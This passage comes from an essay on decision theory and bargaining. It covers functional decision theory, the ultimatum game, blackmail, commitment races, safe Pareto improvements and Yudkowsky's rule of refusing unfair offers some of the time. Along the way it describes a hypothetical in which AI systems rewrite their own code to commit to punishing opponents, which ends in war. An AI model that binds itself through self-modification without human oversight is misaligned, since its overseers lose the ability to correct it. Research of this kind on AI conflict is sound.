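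Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares added an argument that treats accurate and inaccurate predictions as separate cases. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists agree on how to combine the cases once they have evaluated each one, and they agree that the traveller should keep her money if the driver's judgement had nothing to do with her. Any disagreement between them must therefore already exist in the accurate case, where Soares thinks keeping the money is plainly impossible. He described this as a small theorem and said he had sketched a proof but had not had it checked by machine.

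Carlsmith was not fully convinced. An objector could say that the traveller would not in fact be in the desert if she kept the money, and that believing something false about the consequences of one's act is worse than giving up a sure gain. Soares agreed that this, unlike the original objection, was a legitimate objection to his view, but he thought causal decision theorists were the ones making the false claim.

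Carlsmith also questioned what "accurate" means. A driver who tosses a coin and happens to be right has not predicted anything, so accuracy should depend on whether his judgement would have changed if the traveller had chosen differently. Soares accepted this and suggested treating a driver who is right 97.5% of the time as one who reasons correctly about the traveller 95% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Carlsmith doubted that every imperfect predictor can be described this way, and Soares agreed that the two descriptions are not always equivalent.

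Carlsmith's other doubt is the most relevant to refusals. A traveller at the cash machine could reason that, because she is already in town, keeping the money would only show that the driver had misjudged her. Everybody agrees that she should keep it if the driver did misjudge her. Soares answered that she would be treating the driver's accuracy as something she controls. She would also expect to die in any similar case in the future, and would pay in advance to become someone who reasons differently. Carlsmith said he was still confused about this point.

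### After the low offer has arrived

Soares's reply can be adapted to the responder. Suppose the proposer predicts perfectly and wants as much money as he can get. He would never offer $2 to someone who would refuse it. So when a functional responder imagines refusing, she has to imagine that he foresaw it and offered $5. She compares $2 with $5 and refuses.

The hitchhiker's reasoning leads her to pay, which is consistent with her being in town, whereas the responder's leads her to refuse, which is inconsistent with her having received the offer. If she does refuse, either the proposer misjudged her or he predicted her refusal and offered $2 anyway.

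The first case is a proposer who has misjudged the responder. Following Soares's method, a proposer who is right 70% of the time can be treated as one who reads her correctly 40% of the time and tosses a coin the other 60%. The results for offers of $5 and $2 are as follows.

| What the proposer does | Chance | She holds out for $5 | She accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her correctly | 40% | $5 | $2 |
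| Tosses a coin and offers $5 | 30% | $5 | $5 |
| Tosses a coin and offers $2 | 30% | $0 | $2 |
| Average | | $3.50 | $2.90 |

Holding out gains her $3 when he reads her and loses her $2 when the coin produces a low offer. Before the offer arrives, holding out is a good bet. But a responder who holds out and is then offered $2 knows the coin produced the offer. Refusing will lose her $2, and she could have gained the $3 only if he had read her. A functional responder refuses anyway because she is updateless and still gives the case in which he reads her its full 40% weight.

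Every hitchhiker who pays in town has already received the ride that her disposition to pay was meant to get, so the case for paying does not have to rely on a gain in some other case. But every responder who carries out a refusal has failed to get the offer that her disposition to refuse was meant to get. One can therefore accept Soares's argument for paying the driver and still doubt that it supports refusing the $2. Gauthier made the same distinction in his later work, though for a different reason.

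The other possibility is that the proposer predicted the refusal but did not act on it. He may have been unable to offer more, like the proposer whom an experimenter limits to $2. A functional responder accepts in that case. He may instead have been careless, like the man who wanted the coconut, or he may have refused on principle to reward people who hold out.

If the responder can recognise proposers whose offers don't depend on her policy, she can accept low offers from them and refuse low offers from everyone else. If she can't, she has to use one policy for all of them. Suppose some proposers offer $2 whatever her policy is, while the rest predict her perfectly and offer $5 if she holds out and $2 if she doesn't. If she accepts anything, she always gets $2. If she holds out, she gets $5 from the proposers who predict her and nothing from the others, so she does better on average as long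 as the others make up fewer than 60% of proposers. Even then, the only offers she actually refuses are ones her policy could not have improved.

A third explanation is that she is wrong to think she will hold out. If the proposer's predictions are nearly always right, an offer of $2 is evidence that she is about to accept it. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar argument about blackmail: if a perfect predictor has blackmailed someone, that person can be certain that she will not follow functional decision theory. This explanation removes the contradiction, but she still has to decide, and it gives her no reason to accept the $2 or to refuse it.

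### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it is obviously irrational to carry out the refusal once the unwelcome situation has arisen. He imagines a woman who can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the woman is sure that nothing like this will happen to her again. Schwarz thinks she should pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. By the same reasoning, a responder who has been offered $2 can't choose to have been offered $5.

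One defence of refusing, which another commenter relays, is that the person facing the blackmailer may be hypothetical, someone whose behaviour he is considering before he decides whether to act. If so, her refusal would prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He also admits that he can't prove his verdict about the $1 from premises that both sides accept.

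Schwarz's other main example is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather live miserably than not exist, so the theory recommends having children. He follows it and is miserable, even though his decision cannot affect whether he was born. A commenter objects that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor made the same choice for the same reason, and Schwarz replies that he meant a version in which the connection is only probable.

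Schwarz also raises the problem of what else changes when an agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer. The responder imagines that her procedure recommends accepting $2 from a proposer who could have offered more. Should she also imagine that it gives a different answer about a proposer who could not? If she can't hold the second answer fixed, the theory may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

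### Whether the richer agents are the more rational ones

Supporters of functional decision theory often argue that it must be better because agents who refuse blackmail or take one box tend to end up richer. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Schwarz objects that the result depends on which people one compares. Those who pay do much better than those who refuse among people already facing the $1 demand, but in the general population, people known to refuse may do better because fewer blackmailers approach them.

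Greene treats this as a disagreement about how to design an experiment. One could test acts by holding everything else fixed and comparing the results of accepting and refusing. With an offer of $2 already made, those who accept always end up $2 richer. One could instead test decision theories by assigning people different theories before the proposer makes his prediction. In the 70% example, those whose theory recommends holding out average 60 cents more. Both results are correct, but neither settles which experiment measures rationality.

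Greene thinks there is good reason to test decision theories by how well their followers do. If two people have the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, it seems odd that the more rational one should regularly do worse. Defenders of causal decision theory sometimes say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Greene replies that it rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. He excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes people for following a particular theory, such as a demon that kills causal decision theorists. This also answers Schwarz's point that people who follow functional decision theory would do badly if somebody set out to punish them. But Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, and he finds none of the earlier success-based theories he examines entirely satisfactory.

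Schwarz would test theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He argues that selfish causal agents generally do better on this test because they make the most of whatever situation they are in, but he concedes that he can't prove it is the right test. Unlike Greene's experiment, it leaves out the better offers that a disposition attracts, so each test favours the theory its supporter already prefers.

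Schwarz also thinks that people can get most of the benefits of refusing without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and her refusal is rational under causal decision theory. Similarly, a responder who would rather lose $2 than let the proposer keep $8 is not irrational to turn him down, and a proposer who can see that she is proud has reason to offer more. Pride may explain many real refusals, but it doesn't help a responder who cares only about money.

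## When both sides can hold out

A responder who refuses low offers gains only if the proposer adapts to her policy. The proposer may have a policy too, and then each can wait for the other to adapt. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a game that gives both players the same choices. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and if they add up to more, neither gets anything. For example, players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3, but if both write 6, they get nothing.

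Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagined a human playing this game against a machine that can simulate her completely. The machine follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. The human doesn't really know how the theory works, but she has heard that the machine is a very powerful predictor. If she writes 9, she reasons, it will foresee this and write 1. So she writes 9. The machine does foresee it, and since any number above 1 would leave it with nothing, it writes 1. (She stops at 9 because, as in the ultimatum game, demanding all $10 would give the other side no reason to cooperate.)

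The machine's foresight hurts it because she knows about it. If she thought it was guessing, writing 9 would seem much riskier than writing 5. But she can profit even if the machine's predictions are imperfect. Suppose it writes 1 when it detects a 9 and otherwise writes 5. Writing 5 earns her $5 for certain, while writing 9 earns her $9 if the machine detects it and nothing if it doesn't. Writing 9 is therefore better on average if the machine detects it more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. An online discussion of the game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, includes a similar calculation for a smaller version with numbers from 0 to 3, where the threshold is one half.

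One commenter in that discussion argues that being predictable works like a binding commitment for the human, because the machine no longer has to allow for her writing a lower number. Another points out that she could get the same result by showing the machine her number and leaving the room before it replied.

An updateless responder would refuse a low offer, but the updateless machine receives no offer. It works out the human's number by simulating her, and it gives in because it treats that number like any other result of a calculation, as something its own choice could not have changed. Some people see nothing wrong with this. On their view the human might as well be a rock with "9" painted on it, and the best reply to such a rock is 1. But she wrote 9 only because she expected the machine to give in, and she would have written something else if she had expected it to refuse unequal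 splits. The machine would therefore do better to settle its policy before working out her number. How to design an agent that does this without creating other problems is still an open question.

### When both sides bind themselves

The machine could also copy the human and commit to writing 9 whatever she does. If she learns of this before choosing, her best reply is to write 1. If she has already committed to 9, both get nothing.

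This example, with invented payoffs, shows how often that might happen. Two sides are dividing $10. Each either binds itself to demanding $9, without knowing what the other has done, or waits to see what the other does. A side that waits and finds that the other has bound itself takes the remaining $1. If both wait, they split the money equally.

| | The other side waits | The other side binds |
|---|---|---|
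| Payoff from binding | $9 | $0 |
| Payoff from waiting | $5 | $1 |

Each side wants to bind if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will bind. If they have no way to settle who should give way, they may both choose at random. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each side binds just often enough that the other does equally well on average by binding or waiting. Let *q* be the probability that the other side binds. Binding earns 9(1 − *q*) on average and waiting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.8.

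So each side binds 80% of the time, and both bind 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and get nothing. Each expects $1.80, though each would get $5 if both waited. Smaller demands waste far less money. If binding meant demanding $7, each side would bind 40% of the time, both would bind 16% of the time, and each would expect $4.20.

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it cannot retreat. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models this struggle but lets players back down when their demands clash. A player who backs down takes a penalty that rises with the amount conceded, and if neither does, both make new demands in the next round. In the equilibria that Dutta studies, the players always end up dividing the whole surplus, though sometimes after a delay. Greed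 can backfire, because a demand that leaves the other side very little raises that side's penalty for backing down. These players know each other's preferences and penalties and can always retreat, whereas bargainers who can bind themselves permanently are more likely to end up without a deal.

### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who choose acts purely by their expected consequences have a strong incentive to bind themselves as early as possible. Such an agent ignores how a situation came about. It will threaten someone if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate, and it will give in to a credible threat itself unless it has a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver who throws out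 the steering wheel first wins, provided the other driver sees it.

According to Kokotajlo, who commits first depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on the clock. Suppose one bargainer makes his choice on Monday and the other binds herself on Tuesday. If he foresaw her commitment and gave way to it, she won the race although she acted a day later. The human in Slepnev's game wins the same way. She and the machine might write their numbers at the same moment, but the machine works out hers before it settles on its own.

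An agent therefore gains an advantage by committing before it knows much about the other side, even though all the agents would do better if everyone learned more first. Even very capable agents may commit before thinking the matter through. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks his readers to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked and been believed.

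His main example of a disaster involves two advanced AI systems. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are stuck in all-out war.

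Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two farmers are dividing ten acres. One could farm all ten, the other could manage only five, and every acre they farm is worth the same. If they fail to agree, neither gets any land. The Nash solution gives them five acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first farmer about 6.7 acres and the second about 3.3, which is two-thirds of what each could have used. If each farmer has sworn to accept nothing less than his share under the solution that favours him, they need about 11.7 acres between them, even though each is asking only for what he considers fair.

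People rarely end up in fights like this, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems might. He thinks they could make more drastic commitments than people can, by changing their own code, and could more easily prove that they had done so. They might also care less about their reputations. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but in 2020 he added a note that they were among the most important things to think about.

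### Whether anyone has to hurry

Some people reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to race to commit, because it can still do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, and nothing it learns in the meantime will weaken its position.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this. If agents can act this way and prove to others that they will, they should avoid foolish commitments that come from overlooking something. A farmer who had sworn by the Nash solution only because he had never heard of the other one could reconsider. But knowing what the other side demands would weaken an updateless agent's position most, so the agent avoids basing its own demand on that knowledge. If both agents do this, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to stand firm if it expects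 the other to swerve, and their expectations may differ.

The 64% collision rate in the illustration supports this. Neither side was in a hurry, and the result would have been the same however long each had thought before deciding whether to bind, as long as each decided without knowing the other's choice.

An online post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligent AI systems would be under no real time pressure, because a bargainer only needs to commit before looking at the other side's commitment and can avoid looking until it is ready. It must also avoid becoming so complicated that the other side can no longer predict it. The post proposes a way of committing that limits the damage from small mistakes. Each side claims a share of a pie without looking at the other's claim. If the claims overlap, each destroys some of what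 the other gets, in proportion to the overlap and to its own loss. Two sides that each claim 51% would end up with 47% each, losing 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Larger overlaps would destroy much more.

Four days after publishing the post, its author announced a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A bargainer could add an exception to its commitment, to give way to anyone who became immovable before they could have known about the exception. By the post's reasoning, the bargainer loses nothing by adding it, because such opponents would have been immovable anyway. A functional responder makes the same exception when she accepts $2 from a proposer whose offer did not depend on her policy. But if bargainers make this exception, becoming immovable without thinking about it is advantageous after all, and they again have a reason to race to commit first.

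A commenter had suggested a reason not to make the exception. Refusing an immovable opponent penalises the earlier decision to become immovable, even though it does nothing to the opponent as it is now. If most immovable opponents started out as ordinary bargainers who wanted more than a fair share, other people will learn to suspect and refuse all of them. The post's author came to think this might be the better account, but doubted that it guaranteed fair results. Refusal works only if the person deciding whether to become immovable can foresee it, and the human who wrote 9 foresaw that the machine would give way.

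### Why skilled bargainers can still clash

DiGiovanni thinks even very intelligent bargainers can end up in a fight that leaves both worse off than some deal they could have made, because the best choice given what an agent knew when it chose can still turn out worse than the alternatives. Suppose each side in the illustration thinks there is an even chance that the other will bind. Each then expects $4.50 from binding and $3 from waiting, so both bind and get nothing. Both calculated correctly from a wrong forecast of the other, and the mixed equilibrium does not show how two strangers could arrive at the right one. DiGiovanni has since written that equilibrium is a misleading frame for game theory.

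He also distinguishes bargaining from problems of collective action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They agree on the outcome they want and need only a way to reach it, whereas two people dividing a surplus want different outcomes. More intelligence helps players find a way to cooperate, but in a bargain the obstacle is another agent, who may be just as intelligent.

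DiGiovanni thinks that demanding a fair share and resisting unfair demands, for instance by sometimes refusing them, would solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents did it, or if an agent that did it could count on the other side to adapt. He sees no good reason to expect either. Two agents may follow the same decision theory and still model the bargain differently, or learn different lessons from past opponents. And an agent that won't adapt its policy to the other side's, for fear of being exploited, should not be confident that the other side will adapt to it.

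A commenter on the post suggested that an agent might demand less because it knows from the other side's code that a high demand will fail, or because most agents seem to accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities. But an agent that has committed to a high demand can likewise expect the other side to notice the commitment and settle for less. If some agents are known to make high demands, insisting on a fair share against everyone is also risky.

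DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. His criticism seems right for the cases above, where both sides reason well and still end up in conflict because nothing connects one side's choice to the other's. Several proposed remedies are meant to connect those choices or make the conflict less harmful.

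### Making commitments depend on each other

Two players could each commit to a rule that depends on the other's commitment. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a well-known example by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, so neither can gain by switching, and both cooperate. Causal decision theorists can do this as well as anyone.

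The same device works in Slepnev's game. Both players could submit a program that writes 5 if the other program is identical and otherwise writes 10. Anyone who submits a different program gets nothing, so $5 each is stable. But a pair of programs that give one player $9 and the other $1, and write 10 in response to any change, is also stable, because the player with $1 would get nothing by switching. General results called folk theorems show that conditional commitments can support almost any division that gives each player at least what the others could hold them down to, so the players still have to choose which division to enforce.

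DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the idea to bargainers who have secrets. In their example, two countries are close to war over some territory. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by proving it, but the inspectors who confirmed its strength would also find its weak point, which the other country could then attack by surprise. So it may keep its strength secret, and the war goes ahead. Conditional disclosure would let it reveal everything only if the other country had committed to an agreed settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that bargainers who can do this can reach efficient outcomes that they otherwise could not. They assumed that each side can read the other's commitments, that the commitments are binding and that nobody can fake a disclosure. They treated the result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve, and wrote that existing systems lacked these abilities.

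Escape clauses, which may look like a simpler use of conditional commitments, may not help. Each side could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains in an April 2026 agenda that if one side will withdraw its demand when it meets an incompatible one, the other has a reason to make one. Foreseeing this, each may prefer a demand with no escape clause.

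### Delaying the moment when commitments bind

Another remedy is to make every commitment provisional at first. A registry that both sides trust records when each side publishes its commitment. Each side can withdraw its commitment for a fixed period, after which it becomes binding. Only the side that published later may make its final decision about whether to withdraw depend on what the other side decides.

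In a game of Chicken with a one-minute delay, suppose one driver commits to going straight and the other does the same a second later, before noticing the first commitment. Normally they would crash. With the registry, the second driver can file an instruction to withdraw if the first stands firm. The first stands firm, so the second swerves. Both drivers file sealed decisions, because if they could reveal their final decisions early, they would race to do so.

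In the $10 illustration, this would give the earlier side $9 and the later side $1, instead of leaving both with nothing. It saves the surplus but still rewards speed. The later side might also refuse to withdraw, hoping that the earlier one will give in. The remedy also depends on everybody using the registry, and a side that could bind itself instantly somewhere else would have good reason to do so. It would do little for bargainers who predict each other, because their race depends on who foresaw what, not on a timestamp.

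### Lowering the cost of failure

The remaining proposal is to limit the harm when bargaining fails. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea, called *safe Pareto improvements*, in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk informally describes these as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents make the same demands and concessions as before, but if they fail to agree, they do something less destructive than they otherwise would have.

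Single combat is a possible historical precedent. Two armies that cannot agree on terms let a pair of champions fight and abide by the result. In one of the Center's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep both demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to take control without using the device. Both would be better off than if the device went off, and neither would have to lower its demand. They also wouldn't need to agree on what is fair, which the farmers and Kokotajlo's AI systems failed to do.

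Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. An agent gives its successor a new goal that nobody otherwise cares about, and makes the successor care about it slightly more than about the agent's original goal. Anyone threatening the successor then does better to target the new goal. If the threat fails and they carry it out, they destroy nothing that the agent originally valued.

These arrangements can backfire if softening the failure makes either side bargain harder. In the $10 illustration, suppose each side gets $1 instead of nothing when both have bound themselves to $9. That $1 is also what a side gets by giving in completely. If both sides still bind 80% of the time, each side's average rises from $1.80 to $2.44. But binding is now never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other side might wait. If both therefore bind every time, each gets only $1, less than the $1.80 it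 averaged before the change.

The Center discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

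The Center finds the argument for participation independence simple. Under this condition, joining leaves a side in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would have. The Center is less sure of the exact argument for foreknowledge independence, but the illustration suggests one. Two sides that always bind, whether or not the other has joined, satisfy participation independence and still end up with $1 each. Foreknowledge independence rules this out, because without the softer landing they would have bound only 80% of the time.

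Even if everyone keeps to the same demands, each side must be able to check what the other would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, creating a new bargaining problem. According to the Center, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents can overcome these difficulties and will each choose to take part, given certain assumptions about their beliefs and how well they can verify each other's commitments. The Center is now studying how far those assumptions can be relaxed. It expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or the people overseeing them might first make hasty commitments that rule them out.

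## Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Bargainers who insist on a fair share can lose everything if their definitions of fairness differ even slightly, as the two farmers' did. Suppose a responder refuses anything below $5 out of $10, and the proposer offers $4.99 because he honestly believes that is her fair share. They lose the whole $10 over a one-cent disagreement. A responder who accepts every offer never loses a deal this way, but a proposer who foresees this will offer her as little as he can.

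Yudkowsky suggested a policy between these two. The responder always accepts an offer that gives her at least what she considers fair, and accepts a lower one only some of the time. She sets the probability of accepting so that the proposer earns slightly less on average from a low offer than from a fair one. He then gains nothing by making low offers on purpose. If he makes one because he sees fairness differently, they may still reach a deal.

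### The rule for ten dollars

Suppose the responder considers $5 fair. If she accepts a lower offer, *q*, the proposer keeps 10 − *q*. By accepting with probability 5/(10 − *q*), she would leave him with exactly $5 on average, whatever he offered. Yudkowsky raises this fraction to a power just above one, which makes low offers slightly worse for him than fair ones:

probability of accepting *q* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01

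| Offer | Chance that she accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The proposer loses only three cents on average by offering $1 instead of $5. The responder loses more under this policy. When he offers $4, she averages 67 cents less than if she always accepted that offer.

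Yudkowsky also put the rule into a novel, in which children divide 12 jellychips. *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* (Samin, 2024) discusses the passage. A child who considers 6:6 fair and is offered a 7:5 split in the other child's favor should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the other child averages slightly less than six chips. For an 8:4 split, the probability should be a little further below 6/8. The children don't treat a refusal as retaliation, although whether it is a threat depends on the definition of "threat". As they play, they come to agree more about what is fair and refuse fewer offers.

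An earlier version of the idea did not involve chance. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two players in a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma who each get 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One player thinks 12 each is fair, but the other thinks he should get 13 and she should get 11. If she agreed to his terms, people would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favoured themselves. She can accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11 without creating that incentive, because he gets less than the 12 he would have got under her terms. Both still get more than the 8 they would get if they never cooperated.

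Refusing at random achieves the same thing when no such intermediate deal is available. Suppose the farmer who wants 6.7 of the ten acres makes a single offer to his neighbour, who thinks five acres each is fair. The neighbour accepts slightly less than 75% of the time. On average, the first farmer gets just under five acres and the neighbour gets about 2.5, whereas both got nothing when they swore to insist on their own definitions of fairness.

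### When the responder demands too much

A proposer can use the same arithmetic against a responder who refuses anything below $9. If he grants her demand no more than 5/9 of the time and otherwise makes an offer she refuses, she averages at most $5. In Yudkowsky's example, he offers $9 half the time and $1 the other half, so she averages $4.50. He averages 50 cents, though he could get $1 by always giving in. He accepts that loss so that nobody has a reason to become a responder who demands $9.

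Yudkowsky would sometimes refuse unfair offers even from a robot whose code prevents it from accepting less than $9, as long as somebody designed it. Always giving in to such machines would encourage bargainers to turn themselves into them, as the exception for immovable opponents did in commitment races.

If most people consider $5 fair, a responder cannot gain by changing the amount she thinks she deserves. If she decides that she deserves $6 and the proposer $4, she accepts an offer of $5 slightly less than 80% of the time and averages just under $4. If she decides that she deserves only $4, proposers who know this will offer her $4. Either way, she gets about a dollar less than if she had stayed at $5.

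The policy still requires her to refuse offers that she could not have improved. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about using the rule, imagines a proposer who fixed his offer at 20% before hearing anyone's policy. Under the rule, the responder turns down his $2 about 38% of the time. This costs her less than always refusing, but someone who thinks it irrational to refuse the $2 at all will object just as much when she decides by rolling a die.

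### How often people refuse

The acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes for a $10 game come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno showed 306 students in California twenty offers, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1 out of $10. They told the students that each offer came from a different earlier participant. The table compares the results with the rule and with another policy, in which the responder accepts just often enough that the proposer's average earnings equal the amount he offered her.

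| Offer | Rule with exponent 1.01 | Giving the proposer what he offered | Students who accepted | Proposer's average gain from the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 67% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 43% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 25% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 11% | 20% | $1.80 |

The students accepted $4 almost as often as the rule requires, but refused the lower offers much more often. Yudkowsky noticed that their behaviour is closer to the second policy. De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) reported a similar pattern in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*. People in their experiment accepted 98% of equal splits, 45% of offers of 7:3, 17% of 8:2 and 11% of 9:1.

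These rates depend on how the experimenter presents the offers. When Calvillo and Burgeno gave 184 other students a single offer of $2, 54% accepted it. That was twice the rate when $2 was one of twenty offers, and not far below the rule's 62%. Perhaps $2 looks worse next to offers of $5. In both studies, only some students received the money. People refuse hypothetical offers and small sums more readily, so real stakes might bring acceptance rates closer to the rule.

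Yudkowsky attributes the extra refusals to the presence of people who accept nearly anything, since a proposer who can't identify them may gamble on meeting one. Suppose these people accept a $3 offer 90% of the time, earning the proposer $6.30 on average, and everyone else accepts it 70% of the time, earning him $4.90. Offering $3 then beats offering $5 if more than one person in 14 is this easy to exploit. With the exponent of 1.01, the threshold is only about one in 78. If everyone else accepted $3 just 45% of the time, the threshold would rise to 59% of the population. A responder in a population with such people may therefore need to refuse much more often than the rule suggests.

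Few people work this out when they receive a low offer. Calvillo and Burgeno favour the simpler explanation that a low offer provokes an automatic urge to refuse, which people can overcome if they stop to think. Other experimenters had found that people refuse more under time pressure and less after a ten-minute delay. Calvillo and Burgeno's students took a test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong, and those who scored higher accepted more offers. But the scores explained only about 2% of the variation. Higher scorers also accepted more of the fair offers, so they may simply have understood the game better.

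Thinking harder did not bring the students closer to the rule at every offer. Yudkowsky reads Calvillo and Burgeno's graph as showing that the highest scorers accepted $4 about 92% of the time. At that rate, a proposer would earn $5.52 on average by offering $4, which is more than they would earn by offering $5. The rule is meant to remove that incentive.

Human proposers might not notice a difference of three cents anyway. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), 634 students each made 200 offers to a computer that accepted with fixed probabilities, and 425 of them could see the exact probabilities. The lowest offer, 50 points out of 200, earned the proposer 66 points on average, while an offer of 100 earned 55. Even so, the students who could see the probabilities offered an average of 74 points.

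Qi and colleagues found that students who strongly disliked risk made higher offers. Under the rule, such people would readily offer $5 rather than $4, because they would prefer a certain $5 to an 83% chance of $6. But about a tenth of the students were risk-seeking, and the rule might make a low offer look like an attractive gamble to them. A responder who always refused offers below $5 would give them no chance of gaining from a low offer.

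### What counts as fair

The rule starts from a fair share that the responder already has in mind. Yudkowsky suggests that the fair share of $5 could come from the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount they add to the total across every order in which people could join. The first person to join the ultimatum game adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each person's average is $5.

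The same rule can keep an unequal custom in place as easily as an equal one. If nearly everyone thought that responders deserved $3, a responder who thought she deserved $5 would accept $3 only 71% of the time and average $2.14, so she would do better to adopt the common view. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which develops the 2013 idea mathematically, also takes as given the outcomes that each player considers fair.

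Nobody has derived the rule from functional decision theory either. Yudkowsky proposed it informally, and a commenter on *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* recalls him calling a formal derivation an open problem. Another commenter points out that the proposer still has as much reason as the responder to commit to a policy regardless of the other side's policy.

Fairness is harder to define when people are not dividing money. Decision theorists use numbers called utilities to represent how much a person values each outcome. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten would not change their choices, so comparing two people's utilities does not reveal whether they gain equally from a deal. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness*, Yudkowsky accepts this and asks readers to assume a "magical" method has already identified the fair outcome. The responder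 can then set the acceptance probability without a common scale by comparing the proposer's fair gain with his actual gain, both measured on the proposer's own scale, but the responder has to know both gains.

### The reward for lying

The proposer may lie about how much he gains. In the used-car example, the car is worth $5,000 to the owner and $8,000 to the buyer. If both consider an equal division of the surplus fair, the price should be $6,500. Suppose the buyer convinces the owner that the car is worth only $6,000 to him. The fair price now seems to be $5,500. The rule does not protect her if he offers that price, because he appears to be offering half of the surplus. She accepts for certain, and he gains $2,500 instead of $1,500.

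Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper* proves that a bargaining procedure must sometimes reward lying if it meets two conditions. Its deals must be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other deal would be better for one person without being worse for the other, and it must give equal results to people in symmetrical positions. The proof uses two bargains. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to Ann and the second is its value to Bob. A procedure can pick one outcome or a lottery between several.

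| Outcome | True values in the first bargain | True values in the second bargain | Stated values after one person lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Q | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| S | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| T | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

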